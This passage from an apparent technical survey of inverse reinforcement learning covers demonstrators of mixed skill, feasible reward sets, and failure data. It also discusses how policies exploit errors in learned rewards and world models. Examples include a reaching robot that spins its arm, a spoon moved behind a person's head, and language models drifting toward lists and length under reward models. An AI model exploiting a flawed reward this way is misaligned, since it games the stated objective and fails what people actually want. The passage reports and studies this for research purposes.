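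Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller feasible set is never easier than estimating the set for one optimal demonstrator, and that it can take many more observations when the weaker demonstrators choose some actions only rarely.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Often nobody knows how good the demonstrators are, or whether any of them is optimal. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate skill from the demonstrations, using only a record of who gave which one. They assume that a person with skill $\rho$ between 0 and 1 mixes the best policy with random choice among $n$ actions:

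$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{n}.$$

The method estimates the demonstrators' skills and the best policy together. On chess endgames from players in five rating groups, it ranked the groups correctly by skill without using their ratings, though the top two were almost tied. In another test, each of three simulated demonstrators was expert at one of three tasks and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The learned policy scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When all three demonstrators were expert at every task, the learned policy scored 0.89, below the demonstrators' 0.94.

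Skill and policy can be hard to separate. If a driver turns left 70% of the time, she might be perfectly skilled at a task where the best policy is to turn left 70% of the time. Or she might have a skill of 0.4 at a task where turning left is always best, since $0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7$. Beliaev and colleagues show that the method can distinguish these cases if the relationship between the skills needed in different states is known and the demonstrators vary enough.

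The model also cannot represent a person who usually makes the wrong choice. For example, the data might come from a single intersection, where one driver takes the better turn 90% of the time and several others take the worse turn 70% of the time. The model has to treat either the good driver or the others as choosing at random. If everyone drives equally often, the good driver's data outweigh those of four others, but with five the model infers that the worse turn is better. Some other methods for filtering out bad demonstrations have a similar weakness because, according to Brown and colleagues, they need most demonstrations to come from experts.

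*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) does allow for systematic mistakes. In its model, each person follows her own version of the reward, with weights $\theta + \epsilon_i$, and makes random errors at her own rate $\beta_i$. The method estimates the shared weights $\theta$ along with each person's $\epsilon_i$ and $\beta_i$. In a grid world with five simulated demonstrators, the resulting policies did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL. Maximum-entropy IRL treats all the data as coming from one person, so it only matches the demonstrators' average return.

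But the data can't determine which part of a reward is shared. A shared reward of zero with a separate reward for each person would fit just as well. In larger problems, Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalise large personal deviations, but they give no guarantee of finding the true reward. In their grid world, they drew the personal biases at random around zero, which lets different people's biases cancel. If every driver had the same outdated map of the traffic lights, the method would include their common mistake in the shared reward.

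Newer work still makes strong assumptions about how people differ. *Imitating the Imperfect* (November 2026) learns a policy from people of unknown skill, but assumes that everyone mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, in different proportions. That leaves out people who are good at different things.

### Three drivers and three shortcuts

In their May 2026 work on feasible reward sets, Kim and colleagues start with a declared limit, $\varepsilon_k$, on how far each demonstrator $k$ could fall short of optimal. They keep every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. The method needs neither an optimal demonstrator nor a model of how people make mistakes.

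Suppose a city has three possible shortcuts, one by the harbour, one through the market and one across the park. Each either saves a minute or wastes one, so there are eight possible combinations. In fact, all three save a minute. Ana skips only the harbour shortcut, Ben skips only the market one, and Cleo skips only the park one. Someone correctly says that each person's route is at most one minute slower than the best route, which means that each person makes at most one mistake.

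Ana's driving leaves four of the eight possibilities. Ben's leaves two of those four: either all three shortcuts are fast, or the park is fast and the other two are slow. Cleo's driving rules out the second case, because she would be making three mistakes. A planner can now take all three shortcuts, although no driver did. If all three drivers had avoided the harbour and taken the other two shortcuts, four possibilities would have remained, however many similar drivers were added.

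The same reasoning works for longer tasks. Let $d_k$ be demonstrator $k$'s occupancy measure, scaled to add up to 1, so that each entry is a share of her discounted time. As before, Kim and colleagues consider non-negative rewards that sum to 1. A reward $r$ is feasible if

$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k.$$

The linear program for one optimal demonstrator also applies to several imperfect ones, because its ceiling $v$ depends only on the reward and so is the same for all of them. Each declaration adds one linear constraint, so a new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged.

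Kim and colleagues prove a simple condition that guarantees a smaller set. Let $Z$ be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the newcomer's time that she spends outside them. The set shrinks if

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} < \frac{\alpha}{Z}.$$

With 20 visited pairs and a newcomer who spends 40% of her time elsewhere, the threshold is $0.4/20 = 0.02$. A reward of $1/20$ for each visited pair and 0 for everything else shows why. Under this reward, the earlier demonstrators all earn 0.05, the highest possible return, so none of their declarations can exclude it. The newcomer earns $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$, which is 0.02 short. Declaring that she falls less than 0.02 short therefore rules this reward out.

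The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adding a new demonstrator shrinks the set of rewards if and only if, under some reward still in the set, her behavior would be further from optimal than the limit she declared.

### Two ways to recover what an optimal demonstrator would show

A smaller set is useful only if the rewards left in it are good. Kim and colleagues measure this by the *gap*, which is the most that the truly optimal policy, with occupancy $d^*$, falls short of the best achievable return under any remaining reward. If the gap is zero, the truly optimal policy is optimal under every remaining reward. The true reward may still be ambiguous, as it would be after watching an optimal demonstrator.

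One of their guarantees applies when the demonstrators are close to optimal, either individually or on average:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \min_{(d,\varepsilon)} \big\{ \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \varepsilon \big\}.$$

The minimum is over all weighted averages of the demonstrators' occupancies, with their declared shortfalls averaged using the same weights. Suppose some average spends 5% of its time differently from optimal behaviour. The distance is then 0.10, because it counts both the time missing from the right places and the time added to the wrong ones. If the declared shortfall averages 0.02 under those weights, the gap is at most 0.12.

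The other guarantee doesn't require anyone to be close to optimal. It requires that, for every seriously wrong reward $\tilde r$, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour exposes it. Her shortfall under some reward $r'$ that fits optimal behaviour must be within $\delta$ of her declared limit $\varepsilon_k$, and the optimal policy's lead over her must be at least as large under $\tilde r$ as under $r'$. Her shortfall under the wrong reward is then

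$$\underbrace{\text{shortfall of } d^* \text{ under } \tilde r}_{>\,\delta} \;+\; \underbrace{(\tilde r - r') \cdot (d^* - d_k)}_{\ge\, 0} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{shortfall of } d_k \text{ under } r'}_{\ge\, \varepsilon_k - \delta} \;>\; \varepsilon_k,$$

which breaks her declaration. If this holds for every reward under which the optimal policy falls more than $\delta$ short, the gap is at most $\delta$.

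In the city, suppose the wrong reward makes the harbour slow and the other two shortcuts fast. The best route then falls one minute short. Ben is one minute behind the best route under both the true reward and the wrong one, so the middle term is zero. The total is $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$ minutes, more than the one minute his declaration allows.

Kim and colleagues describe this as a guarantee from sufficient coverage, but the declared limits also have to be nearly exact. If someone declares that each driver is at most two minutes short, five of the eight possibilities remain.

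### When many bad demonstrators outvote a good one

Kim and colleagues also construct cases where their constraints nearly or exactly identify the best action but two standard kinds of estimator make a large error.

Suppose one driver takes the better turn 99% of the time, and many others always take the worse one. Each driver has a declared limit on how far she falls short of optimal. The limits are correct: 0.01 for the good driver and 1, the largest possible shortfall, for the others. The maximum-entropy method sets each driver's $\beta$ from her limit. If it uses 10 for the good driver and 1 for the others, 27 bad drivers are enough to make the inferred reward favour the worse turn by at least 0.5. Under the feasible-set method, the bad drivers' limits rule out no reward functions, and the good driver's limit keeps any preference for the worse turn to about 0.01. This result doesn't cover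 Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, which estimates the $\beta$ values from the data and gives each person her own bias.

The counterexample for ranking methods such as T-REX has three actions. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the second-best, and one always takes the worst. The ranking records only that each of the first three demonstrators did better than the last. Two of these comparisons favour the second-best action and one favours the best, so the estimator gives all the reward to the second-best. If the ranking also recorded that the best demonstrator beat the two middling ones, the estimator would give all the reward to the best action, so the example shows the danger of an incomplete ranking. Ana, Ben and Cleo present a different problem because they are equally good at driving and can't be ranked at all.

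### Tests with portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested their method in a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent elsewhere. The simulated demonstrators acted as if the portals they didn't know about weren't there. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

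| What the demonstrators knew | Number of demonstrators | Feasible-set method | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| One more portal each time | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| A different single portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| A different single portal | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

When each of the 20 demonstrators knew only one portal, the maximum-entropy method barely improved, because 19 of them walked past any given portal. The feasible-set method improved greatly, and Kim and colleagues see this as support for their coverage guarantee.

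However, the declarations probably weren't the only reason. All the demonstrators had a declared limit of 0.1. No policy can earn more than the largest entry in the reward function, so any reward with no entry above 0.1 satisfies every declaration. This includes a constant reward, which would score a perfect 0 in the table because it makes every policy optimal. To avoid such rewards, the method picks the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse.

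The driver example suggests that this choice matters. Suppose each driver knew only one of the three shortcuts and had a declared limit of two minutes. Those limits would still be consistent with all three shortcuts being slow, since each driver would then be making only one mistake. A baseline driver who took no shortcuts would rule that out, because the other drivers could not have a lead over her if all the shortcuts were slow.

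A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to learn a score for answers to arithmetic questions. Each answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The experiment tested whether the learned score was higher for a correct answer than for the same answer with one wrong tool.

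With the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. But the feasible-set method again had a baseline, an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool. Subtracting it from the demonstrations leaves only their correct calls. The maximum-entropy method didn't have this information, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the declared limits.

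### Who decides how far short people fall?

Someone has to supply the declared limits on shortfall, but shortfall is measured under the reward that the researcher is trying to find. A racing team can measure how many seconds a trainee loses per lap, but those seconds don't show how far short the trainee falls if the professional also cares about tyre wear and safety. If the professional cares only about lap time, there is no need to infer his reward.

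Setting a limit too high leaves more wrong rewards in the set, but setting one too low can exclude the true reward. Suppose a researcher wrongly declares Ana perfect and allows Ben and Cleo two minutes each. The only remaining possibility is that the harbour is slow and the other two shortcuts are fast. This is wrong, but the data don't contradict it. But if the researcher declared all three drivers perfect, no possibility would remain, which would show that at least one declaration was wrong.

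When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them while watching for broken constraints and checking performance on validation data. The constraints would not reveal the mistake about Ana, and a performance check could reveal it only if someone can recognise good performance without the inferred reward.

Comparing two people may be easier than judging how far each is from perfect. Kim and colleagues show that these comparisons can be added together. If Ana's return is at least 2 higher than Ben's, and Ben's is at least 3 higher than Cleo's, then under any reward function consistent with both comparisons, the best and worst policies must differ in return by at least 5. This rules out a constant reward, and nobody needs to know what perfect behaviour looks like.

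### What failed attempts add

A failed attempt shows what to avoid. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, point out that people who learn by trial and error produce many failures anyway, and that failing on purpose is sometimes easier than succeeding. Their method extends maximum causal entropy IRL. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, the learned policy still matches the feature totals of the successful demonstrations, but the objective gains a term

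$$\sum_k w_k z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the difference between the policy's total for feature $k$ and the total in the failures. The method learns the weights $w_k$, and the term favours policies that differ strongly from the failures. In simulations and on data from a real robot, this method learned faster and generalised better than the standard one, especially when there were few successes.

In the city, one failed trip could replace Cleo's demonstration. Ana's and Ben's demonstrations leave one wrong possibility, that only the park is fast. If that were true, the best route would take the park and avoid the other two shortcuts. If someone has driven that route and called the trip a failure, only the true possibility is left.

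This depends on the label being right. Brown and colleagues note that the method needs someone to mark which attempts failed and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The label also applies to the whole attempt. If a driver takes all the right roads but arrives late because of a flat tyre, labelling her trip a failure also counts against the roads she chose.

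## When does a learned reward fail outside the data it was fitted to?

A learned reward can rank every recording correctly, including those the researcher kept back as a test, and still lead a planner to bad behaviour. The test checks the reward only on behaviour like the demonstrators', but the planner searches for whatever behaviour the reward rates highest. If that behaviour is unlike anything in the recordings, nobody has checked its rating. Statisticians call a difference between the states in the training data and the states met in use *covariate shift*, and here the planner causes it by maximising the reward.

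### Progress or time alive

Suppose a player records three attempts at a video game and ranks them. In the worst, she makes 1 unit of progress and survives 1 minute. In the next, she makes 2 units and survives 2 minutes, and in the best, 3 units and 3 minutes. A reward for progress gives these attempts returns of 1, 2 and 3, as does a reward for time alive or a reward of twice the progress minus the time alive. Holding out a fourth attempt, with 2.5 units of progress and 2.5 minutes alive, wouldn't help to choose between the three rewards, because they would all give it a return of 2.5.

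The rewards disagree once progress and time come apart:

| Reward | Fast: 10 progress, 2 minutes | Idle: 0 progress, 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 10 | 0 |
| Time alive | 2 | 12 |
| Twice progress minus time alive | 18 | −12 |

If the player wants progress, a planner that maximises time alive will choose the idle behaviour, even though its reward fits her ranking perfectly. Any reward that gives progress a weight of $a$ and time alive a weight of $1-a$ fits the three attempts equally well. The fast behaviour returns $10a + 2(1-a)$ and the idle one returns $12(1-a)$, so the idle behaviour scores higher whenever $a$ is below 0.5. As with the side room that the demonstrator never entered, more attempts of the same kind wouldn't show which weight is right.

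When Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on *Pong*, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss. This is probably because all 12 demonstrations were defeats, and better defeats tend to be longer. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so a 21–1 defeat takes 22 points to play, while a 21–15 defeat takes 36. But a 21–1 victory is as short as a 21–1 defeat. T-REX still beat the best demonstration, because a reward for long games is a good guide to improvement until the player starts winning.

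### Why test accuracy isn't enough

Suppose a learned reward ranks 999 of 1,000 possible behaviours correctly but rates the worst one above all the others. It orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, because only 999 of the 499,500 pairs include that behaviour. A planner that searches all 1,000 for the highest reward will still pick the worst behaviour.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues compare a learned reward's average error on the data with the *regret* of the policy that maximises it, meaning how far that policy's return falls below the best possible. They prove that a low enough error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

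The two results are consistent because what counts as a "low enough" average error depends on how rare the relevant behaviour is in the data. If an action makes up one in 10,000 of the actions in the data, an average error of 0.001 allows an error as large as 10 on that action. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 on it, the average error must be at most 0.00001. If the action never appears in the data, even an average error of zero doesn't limit the error on that action.

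### Robots that learn the wrong reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured this gap on simulated robots that had to reach a target with a two-jointed arm, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They recorded a skilled policy with varying amounts of random noise and used the true reward to label which recording in each pair was better. They trained a neural network on 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a policy on the reward the network had learned.

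| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The policies did maximise the learned reward. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Under the learned reward, this policy scored 45.0, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4.

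In nearly all the feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore rose as the spoon moved further back, when it should have risen as the spoon got closer to the mouth. These are equivalent until the spoon reaches the mouth, but after that the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved towards the back of the person's head.

More data of the same kind helped only sometimes. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6% to 60%, but the reaching robot never got above 10% and the scratching robot stayed near zero. With the larger datasets, the learned reward for a simulated running robot roughly matched the true one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

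They then tested what makes such errors worse.

**Irrelevant inputs.** The reaching robot spun because joint speed was weakly correlated with the true reward in the recordings. A small weight on speed does little harm while speeds stay low, but the policy could reach speeds far above any in the recordings. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the robot's performance. This change didn't help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position matters to the true reward and the network had used it incorrectly.

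Noisy labels can make a learned reward fail even when training correctly models the judge's mistakes. One simulated judge made random errors according to the Boltzmann formula that the training assumes. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong in the datasets where the researchers counted, and test accuracy stayed high, yet the policies did much worse. The researchers also measured the distance between learned and true rewards, using a measure related to STARC. In the feeding task, this judge's labels gave a smaller distance on the recordings (0.136, compared with 0.165 for error-free labels) but a larger one on the states the trained policy visited (0.164, compared with 0.130).

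A learned reward can fail when it lacks relevant inputs. In a feeding task, when the learned reward had no inputs describing the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. With all the relevant inputs, it succeeded 97% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the food information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

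The learned reward for scratching failed even with every relevant input and no label errors, because a successful scratch depends on contact, force and movement together. Adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened greatly improved performance, but choosing that input requires knowing in advance what the person wants.

### A glass of water on a grid

Ordinary inputs can mislead a learned reward. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks that each contain a misleading clue. In three of them, the agent walks to a goal carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, but the agent can make the water still by stopping anywhere. In another,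 the agent has to pick up a key. Most keys are yellow in training, but keys can be any colour in the test.

Chen and colleagues' method chooses recordings whose place in the ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, then asks a judge enough questions to insert each one into a complete ranking. In a task with lava between the agent and the goal, it achieved an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning, mostly because its learned reward relied on the wrong clue less often. It had a higher average than standard learning in all six tasks, but every method did poorly when the agent had to find a particular door. With five runs per task, they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also kept the error rate in the labels low, and a wrong answer could misplace a recording relative to many others.

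### Asking several rewards

If several rewards fit the data equally well, a planner can use all of them, as an *ensemble*, and avoid behaviour that they score differently. In the video game, the three rewards give the fast behaviour scores of 10, 2 and 18, and the idle one 0, 12 and −12. A planner that compares behaviours by their lowest score picks the fast one, because its lowest score is 2 and the idle one's is −12.

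But the ensemble has to contain rewards that disagree. Suppose three training runs produce weights on progress of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. These rewards give the fast behaviour 2, 2.8 and 3.6, and the idle behaviour 12, 10.8 and 9.6. All three score idling higher, and their agreement makes that choice look safe.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed both effects in language models. They trained reward models on people's comparisons of written responses, using the same kind of formula as T-REX. The 25 models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on test comparisons. But two models that had started from separately pretrained networks disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Training a language model on one of the rewards increased the disagreement.

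Ensembles of reward models helped, especially when their members came from separately pretrained networks. When the largest reward models picked the best of many summaries, an evaluator rated the chosen summary above the original model's output 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built on one pretrained network, and 90% with an ensemble built on five. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it might share some of the reward models' errors, but the ensembles also did better when judged by a language model that wasn't trained on those comparisons.

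The ensembles did not correct errors that all their members shared. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists. After training on the ensemble's reward, about half of the assistant's responses did. Summaries doubled in length in one task, but in another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can lead a language model to produce outputs far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

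A policy can be optimised for the average of $n$ independently trained rewards. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that, as $n$ grows, this policy's true return approaches that of a policy optimised for the average of all the rewards the training procedure could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If independent errors have a typical size of 1, averaging 25 rewards reduces their typical size to 0.2, but an error of 1 that all the rewards share stays at 1.

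*Ensembles of ready-made judges* have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school maths problems, using the judgements of several models as the reward. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge.

### A lower bound on performance

An ensemble contains only a few rewards, but a Bayesian method can sample many thousands, weighted by how well they fit the data, and check whether a policy does well under nearly all of them. Ramachandran and Amir's version has to solve a planning problem for every reward it considers, which takes too long for Atari games. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using ranked demonstrations.

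The method first trains a network to summarise each screen as 64 features and treats the reward as a weighted sum of these features, with weights $w$. It then samples values of $w$, favouring those that make the rankings most probable under T-REX's formula. The network computes each demonstration's feature totals only once, so checking a new $w$ takes a few multiplications, and a laptop can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes. With the standard method, a single sample would take more than ten hours on a powerful graphics card.

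To evaluate a policy, the researchers run it 100 times, average its feature totals and compute its return under every sampled reward. They use the value that 95% of these returns exceed as a lower bound on performance. The table shows results for policies partly trained on the true score, a policy trained on the learned reward, and a policy that does nothing.

| Game | Policy | True score | Average predicted return | Lower bound |
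|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

In *Beam Rider*, doing nothing keeps the player alive until the emulator stops the game, so this policy has a high average predicted return. Its lower bound on return reveals the problem, because the policy's return is very low under some plausible rewards. In *Breakout*, the best policy looked the riskiest by the same measure. It scored 401, while the best demonstration scored 32, so the demonstrations gave little evidence about what happens at such scores. A low bound of this kind therefore can't show whether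 unfamiliar behavior is good or bad.

In *Seaquest*, the bound failed in the more dangerous direction. At least 95% of the sampled rewards gave the idle policy a return above 842, so the uncertainty estimate did not reveal the error.

Time alive also distorted the method's evaluation of recordings of a person playing *Space Invaders*. A game in which the player hid behind a barrier and scored nothing got a lower bound of 39.0, while one in which the player shot some of the aliens and scored 315 got 25.9. The player had survived longer in the game spent hiding. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the order was correct, with 13.8 for hiding and 15.0 for shooting.

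Other ways of estimating uncertainty made different mistakes. An ensemble of five T-REX networks rated the idle policy poorly in all five games, but in *Breakout* it rated a policy that scored 389 below one that scored 2. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to produce varied predictions, rated the idle policy far too highly in *Breakout*, *Enduro* and *Seaquest*.

Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampling works well and the rankings are accurate. The features matter most for shared errors. If time alive were a feature in the video-game example and progress were not, every reward that fitted the ranking would wrongly favour idling, and the method would show no uncertainty about this result.

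### Staying close to the data

Another defence is to stop the policy from moving far from behaviour on which the reward has been tested. When training language models, researchers usually subtract a penalty of $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one, $\pi_0$. The best policy under this objective gives a response $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, \exp\big(r(y)/\lambda\big).$$

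If the learned reward overrates a response by $e$, the response's weight in this formula increases by a factor of $\exp(e/\lambda)$. For an error of 1, the factor is about 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 1 and about 148 when $\lambda$ is 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this relationship to explain why weakening the penalty makes errors in the reward much more harmful.

A strong penalty discourages improvements as well as errors. In the video game, a penalty large enough to prevent 12 minutes of idling might also prevent the player from making 10 units of progress in 2 minutes. Fluri and colleagues prove that a learned reward with low error can still lead to high regret even when the policy is penalized in this way.

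Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how far one of their robots' behaviour had moved from the recordings, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward as a penalty. The policy did even worse, apparently because it learned to exploit errors in the classifier as well. The classifier stayed fixed while the policy trained, so this result doesn't rule out penalties that adapt to the policy. The next section describes some methods that learn only from recordings and instead lower the reward itself outside the data.

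### Adding examples of what goes wrong

Ensembles, bounds and penalties are meant to limit the damage from missing evidence, but sometimes a researcher can supply the evidence. In the video game, ranking the idle behaviour below the worst demonstration rules out the reward for time alive, because the ranking requires $12(1-a) < 1$, so $a$, the weight on progress, has to be above 0.91.

Adding ranked recordings also worked in Atari games. After Brown and colleagues added one idle recording of *Seaquest* at the bottom of the ranking, the lower bound for doing nothing fell from 842.5 to −578.2. In *Breakout*, they added two recordings, ranking the idle policy last and the high-scoring policy first, and the bound for the high-scoring policy rose from −370.2 to 289.1.

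These tests only re-evaluated policies the researchers already knew about. Training a new policy on the corrected reward might have exposed another error. In the video game, the extra comparison is still consistent with both a reward for progress and a reward for twice progress minus time. If one behaviour makes 10 units of progress in 12 minutes and another makes 7 in 2 minutes, the first reward favours the slower behaviour, 10 to 7, while the second favours the quicker one, 12 to 8.

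Tien and colleagues ran what they call a preliminary test of whether repeated correction would solve this. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten recordings of the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old recordings, and continued training both the reward and the policy. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

Repeated correction can produce a good policy even if the learned reward only corrects the mistakes that policy made during training. Using the reward to train a new policy from scratch is therefore a stricter test of whether it represents the goal than checking the original policy. McKinney, Duan and colleagues ran this test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* and found that learned rewards could fail it.

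### Robot rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent reward models for robots are trained on far more varied data, and some can detect failures in new scenes. *Robometer* (2026) tested its reward model on 100 recordings of a robot arm, 70 of them failures, in scenes outside its training data. The model scored 0.94 out of 1 at detecting failures when the task was to move a banana and 0.91 when it was to move a mouse. But the robot in these recordings wasn't acting to maximise the model's reward. A policy trained on that reward is much more likely to find its errors.

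A reward trained on narrower data can fail in a new scene even without such pressure. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), one learned reward gave meaningless scores when the scene changed, even for a recording of a successful attempt, because its training data didn't include the new scene.

Much recent work deliberately collects examples of failure. *DenseReward* (2026) generates them in simulation, and leaving them out of the training data raised the average error in predicted progress from 0.081 to 0.131. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) contains 124,354 robot recordings with many kinds of failure across 85 tasks. Its reward model predicts what went wrong as well as whether the robot completed the task. In five tasks, policies trained on this reward did better than those trained on a reward for task completion alone. This is stronger evidence than a lower prediction error because it measures how well policies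 perform after training on the reward.

Failures are expensive to record on real robots, so Thiruvenkadam and M. (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compare four sources of failure data: people guiding the robot by hand, the robot's own attempts, videos of people, and simulations built from real scenes. They score the resulting reward models on 250 human-labelled robot attempts, then train a robot policy with selected models to check whether a better score leads to better behaviour.

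## Does a learned world model help?

Researchers often find out that a learned reward is wrong by letting a program act on it. That is risky on a public road and unacceptable in a hospital. A *world model*, a learned predictor of what happens after an action, lets them run the program in simulation instead.

In IRL, a world model predicts what an agent would do under a candidate reward, and the fitting loop compares this prediction with the demonstrations. The model also lets the learner practise without acting in the real world. For the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, a road map served both purposes. There is no equivalent for how a patient responds to drugs or how a mug slides in a gripper, so researchers have to train a model on recordings, and its errors can affect both the predictions and the practice.

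### Learning only from recordings

In *offline IRL*, the learner gets a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions in the real world. The recordings often include a few expert demonstrations and many attempts of mixed quality. The mixed attempts reveal little about what the expert wants, but they show how the world responds to actions. For example, a recording of a bad driver skidding shows how a car behaves on ice.

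Suppose the recordings include no trips near a river, and the model wrongly predicts that a road crosses it. The crossing would take 5 minutes, while the expert's route around the river takes 15. Even with the right reward, a planner that uses this model will drive to the river. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) calls this problem *model exploitation*, where a policy finds and uses transitions that the model gets wrong to achieve high predicted returns that it can't achieve in reality.

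The imaginary road also distorts the inferred reward. A method that assumes the expert is optimal must infer that she dislikes something about the crossing at least as much as 10 extra minutes of driving. If the city later builds a bridge there, a planner with this reward may avoid it. This error is the reverse of the one in Nottingham, where the map wrongly ruled out a usable road.

A policy trained offline can exploit errors in the model and the reward together. The model may wrongly predict that an action leads to some unfamiliar state, and the reward may wrongly rate that state highly. Because the policy never tries the action in the real environment during training, neither mistake is discovered then.

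### Lowering the reward where the model is unsure

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, deal with both kinds of error by making the reward itself cautious. Their method alternates between improving a policy inside the world model and adjusting the reward $r$ to reduce

$$L(r) = Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all data}}[\beta(s,a)\,r(s,a)] + Z\,\psi(r).$$

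The first term lowers the reward for what the current policy does in the world model. The second raises it for what the expert did. The third adjusts the reward for each recorded state-action pair by a weight $\beta$, which is positive where the model predicts well. The last term, $\psi$, keeps the rewards from growing too large. $Z$ is 1 plus the average weight, which keeps the terms in balance. If every $\beta$ is zero, the objective is ordinary maximum-entropy IRL inside a learned model.

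To set the weights, Yue and colleagues train several neural networks to predict the next state and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The researcher chooses a threshold above which a prediction counts as uncertain. Suppose there are 5,000 pairs from the expert and 5,000 from other recordings, and the predictions for 1,000 of each are uncertain. The method takes the weight from the 1,000 uncertain expert pairs and spreads it evenly over the 8,000 pairs that the model predicts well. If each expert pair started with a weight of 1, the remaining expert pairs now have a weight of 1.125 each, and the well-predicted pairs from other recordings have 0.125 each.

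A low reward from this method may therefore reflect the model's uncertainty about a state, even if the expert liked being there. That is a sensible precaution for a robot, but it makes the reward a less reliable description of what the expert wants. When Yue and colleagues trained a new policy on the learned reward, this time in the real environment, the policy performed more stably than one trained on the true reward. They attribute this to the caution built into the learned reward.

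### How model errors add up

Yue and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse than the expert a policy $\pi$ can be:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tau, \hat\tau)\big] + 2 D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat\eta^{\pi}, \tilde\eta_E) + 2 D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\tilde\eta_E, \eta_E).$$

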